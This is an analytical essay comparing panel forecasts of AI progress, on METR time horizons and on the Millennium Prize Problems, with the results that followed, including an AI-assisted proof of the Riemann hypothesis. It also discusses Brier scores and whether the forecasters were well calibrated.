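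A reader of that article pointed out that the test was small, with only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. Four earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The forecast was still much too low, because the question was about the best single model, but the jump in ability was smaller than it appears from the scores.

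In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast a more general measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times how long skilled people need for a range of software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR calls this length the model's time horizon, a term unrelated to how far ahead a forecast looks. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour and a half.

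| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
| Year of 80% success on eight-hour tasks | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This had already reached the public's forecast for the end of the year and was close to the other two groups' forecasts.

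Extending the trend would have given an earlier date for eight-hour tasks than any of the three groups did. Going from an hour and a half to eight hours takes about 2.4 doublings. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimates that the 50% measure doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027. If the task length doubled every four months, as some people inferred from more recent models, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027.

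Extrapolating from the May result at the same two rates gives a date between about October 2026 and February 2027. METR published an expanded set of tasks on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. If the 80% measure has kept pace, even the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 was too late, and the public's forecast of 2037 was too late by about a decade.

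Specialists who know the measure well have made the same mistake. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on tasks lasting 24 hours, deliberately going somewhat above the long-run trend. Weeks later METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, up from about five, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, though, with a range from 5 to 66 hours.

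The uncertainty comes partly from the human times, since few people have attempted the longest tasks and some of the times are guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in these times could make every model's time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the rate of doubling by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so it would move the date of the eight-hour result by five to eight months, which is small compared with the nine years between the forecasts.

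Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. It was therefore much easier for AI systems to progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Someone extending the trend from the easier range would have had good reason to expect progress to slow, but it did not.

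Success on these tasks is also weak evidence of ability at work that a computer can't check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such abilities are getting harder to measure. In METR's new tests, models designed ways of evaluating AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A panellist could therefore be far too cautious about eight-hour programming tasks and still be right to doubt that AI will soon replace most professionals.

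### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven mathematical problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. Only one had been solved by the summer of 2025. In August and September of that year, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the other six. The experts' median estimates were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates.

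On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and the company's AI model, Claude, supplied a crucial idea late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two organisations that maintain the proof-checking system endorsed it the next day.

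The panel's experts had argued about this possibility. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts who gave high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Those who gave low forecasts argued that such problems need deep new concepts, which existing kinds of AI could not produce. One specialist wrote that current AI did not seem capable of this sort of creative mathematics. Knowing mathematics helped people see how hard the problems were, but not how fast AI was improving.

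Many of the cautious also pointed to the record of one solution in 25 years. If that rate of 4% per year continued, the chance of another solution would be 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The first two figures are close to the experts' medians, so their short-term forecasts were about what someone would get by extending the old rate and assuming that AI would help with any new solution.

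The table also includes forecasts by Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the project, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The figures in brackets are Brier scores, calculated assuming the proof counts for all three dates.

| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% (0.81) | 20% (0.64) | 60% (0.16) |
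| Mayland | 2% (0.96) | 40% (0.36) | 80% (0.04) |
| Old rate continues | 9% (0.83) | 19% (0.66) | 46% (0.29) |

Mayland gave only 2% for the earliest date, 2027, because of the question's rules, not because he doubted AI. The answer is "no" unless there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution. The prize rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so Mayland concluded that a solution would have to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027. For the 2030 deadline, where the rules leave more time, he gave twice the probability of the median expert.

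On that reading the answer for 2027 will be "no", although AI helped to prove the hypothesis 13 months before the deadline. Mayland's score for 2027 would then be 0.0004 instead of 0.96, and the median expert's 0.01 instead of 0.81. A looser reading is possible, because the question requires a report of a solution, not the award of the prize. On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), but added that a rigorous human understanding of the proof was still to come and that its evaluation would remain unhurried.

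A second problem may raise the same difficulty. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) states that the question about the equations of fluid motion had "apparently been settled" by September 2026, but not what part AI played. Two years after September 2026 is also past the end of 2027.

If the proof counts, it can shift our confidence between forecasters, though a single outcome can't show that the experts were badly calibrated. A tenth of the experts had given at least 44.5% for 2027, and a quarter had given 3% or less. If we had trusted someone at 44.5% and someone at 3% equally, we should now favour the first by about 15 to 1. That is substantial evidence about those two forecasts, but it comes from a single question, and someone who is optimistic about everything would have gained just as much as someone with insight.

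The same improvements in AI models probably led to the proof, the programming scores and the test results that surprised forecasters in the 2022 tournament. These surprises are therefore not independent, and they amount to one large error about the speed of AI progress.

As on PredictionBook and Metaculus, a question with a distant deadline can close early only if the event has happened, so the first results are bound to make forecasters look too cautious. The panel's forecasts for self-driving taxis and AI-discovered drugs could still prove too high, as the 2022 forecasts for hydrogen and carbon removal did, but any such errors would take longer to appear.

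We can't tell from the proof whether experts forecast AI better than the public, because all the groups had given similar answers. The questions they disagreed on are more useful for comparing them. Superforecasters seem likely to be the most accurate on eight-hour tasks, and the public the least. Experts expected much more than the public on FrontierMath and working hours, but those forecasts run to the end of 2030.
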